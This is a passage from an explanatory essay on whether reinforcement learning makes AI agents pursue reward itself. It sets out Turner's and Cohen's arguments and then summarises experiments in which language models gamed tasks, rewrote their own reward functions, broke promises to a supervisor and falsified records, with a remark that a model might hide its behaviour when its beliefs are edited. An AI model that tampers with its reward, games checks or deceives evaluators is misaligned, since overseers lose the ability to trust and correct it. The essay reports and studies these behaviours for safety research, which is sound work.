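where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Suppose a robot has one parameter, cleans with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and otherwise covers its sensor. At $\theta=0$, it cleans half the time. If it cleans and the reward is 1, then with $\alpha=1$ the update raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and the probability of cleaning to about 62%. If the reward is 0, nothing changes.

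If the robot never tries the cover in training, each reward for cleaning makes it less likely to use the cover later, even though the cover would bring more reward. If it does try the cover and receives a reward of 1, training makes it more likely to use the cover again. Turner advises keeping the source of reward out of an AI's reach until the AI can understand how tampering would affect it.

He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the AI later works out what the button does. If training has made it care about rubbish in bins, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and less rubbish would end up in bins. This is close to Omohundro's argument that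 agents want to keep their goals.

Turner argues that selecting the policies that get the most reward need not produce policies that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet most people don't make that their aim.

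Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so practical systems don't explore that way and may never discover that tampering would increase their reward.

Turner agrees that AIXI would kill people and wirehead unless its reward were something like a constant. He considers this irrelevant to alignment because he knows of no real training process that approaches AIXI as it improves. So he disputes whether trained systems will plan over reward, not the argument's conclusion about agents that do.

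### Replies to Turner

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO, which adjust a policy directly. Other agents, such as Kim and Lee's AIQI, choose actions by comparing predicted rewards, so reward is their target. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is.

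Cohen's reply, in his Hear This Idea interview, doesn't depend on the algorithm. An agent that has to learn new tasks as they come up needs some observation that it treats as evidence about its goal. In an unfamiliar video game, that observation is the score. Whether or not anyone calls it reward, the observation reaches the agent through a physical process that the agent can interfere with. For example, a chatbot that tried to hear "perfect, that's great" as often as possible could tamper with its microphone.

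On this view, the disagreement is partly about words. Turner might say that a chess program just wants to win. Cohen would say that it believes reward comes only from winning, because it is enormously biased towards that hypothesis. Both descriptions predict the same moves. Cohen prefers his own because it draws attention to the bias and to what happens without it.

He also thinks evolution is a poor guide to future training. It is slow, and it tests people only in situations that have occurred. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent to have had much effect on what people want. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test policies in imagined situations like this and quickly discard those that miss out on reward. He doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

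The argument about new tasks is the strongest of these replies, but the agent's evidence about its goal needn't be something it wants to maximise. A robot could treat its owner's spoken requests as evidence of what the owner wants. If it knew that recordings it made itself weren't evidence, it would gain nothing by playing them into its microphone. The value learner that understood its sensor cover was indifferent to the covered reading for the same reason.

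Cohen's last point assumes a system that gets close to the maximum reward even in situations very unlike its training. Turner doubts that training will produce such a system. A cleaning robot trained with a working sensor might learn to pursue clean floors, high readings or reward itself, and it would behave the same way in each case until it could cover the sensor. The training record fits all three goals, so the robot's developers face the same problem as the agent with the camera.

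### Experiments on language models

Experiments can show whether trained models meet some of the six assumptions, though not whether the assumptions imply the conclusion. In particular, they can test whether models form beliefs about what earns reward and act on those beliefs.

Language models are a hard case for Turner's argument. He accepts that if an agent is already thinking about reward when it acts, reward will reinforce that thinking. A language model is trained on text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so such thoughts can occur early. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet tried to analyse this case.

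In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to game. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that some models later rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to, though in less than 1% of trials. Neither retraining them to stop gaming the tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

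The experiment shows that models can progress from simple gaming to tampering, but the series of tasks was artificial. The low rate of tampering fits Turner's view that trained systems mostly don't pursue reward for its own sake. It is weaker evidence against Cohen and colleagues, whose argument concerns much more capable agents that plan over long periods.

Gaming itself is much more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In four pairs of open models, this training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. But a model can game a test out of a habit that training has reinforced, without any concept of reward. The models that learned to inflate their own grades in the experiment by Africa and Ting may also have acted out of such a habit.

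To separate the two, researchers have to change what a model believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured one kind of behaviour and the company's leadership favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the models had no example to copy.

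The conflict between the two authorities is essential because, in early trials with only one, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users. The researchers used fine-tuning because a model can recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test and answer accordingly.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't complete its work without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

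| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before the fine-tuning. The big change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model keep its word. The results were similar in a second task, where the model could falsify records.

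The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models' average tendency to side with the grader grew during training, though the growth was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the result changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

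These results are evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's essay, which is that beliefs about reward have little effect on what a trained model does. But they don't show that o3 meets his definition of a reward optimizer. The model that broke its promise also completed its task, and its choice of quotation marks required no sacrifice, so it never had to give up the task for the reward. Højmark and colleagues also say that their measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

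The results are relevant to the formal argument because they support the idea that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose beliefs about reward guide its actions. The researchers supplied those beliefs, so the results don't show a model choosing to find out where its reward comes from. The model could also satisfy the grader without taking control of it.

The researchers then tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards that were easy to obtain by cheating. On short programming tasks, they measured how much more often a model used a style when the grader preferred it than when the grader preferred the alternative. The average difference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned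 the cheats, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a few tricks.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and methods many times to get reliable results, so if another model showed no effect, poor documents might be the cause. They are also unsure that the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone has changed its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise behave.
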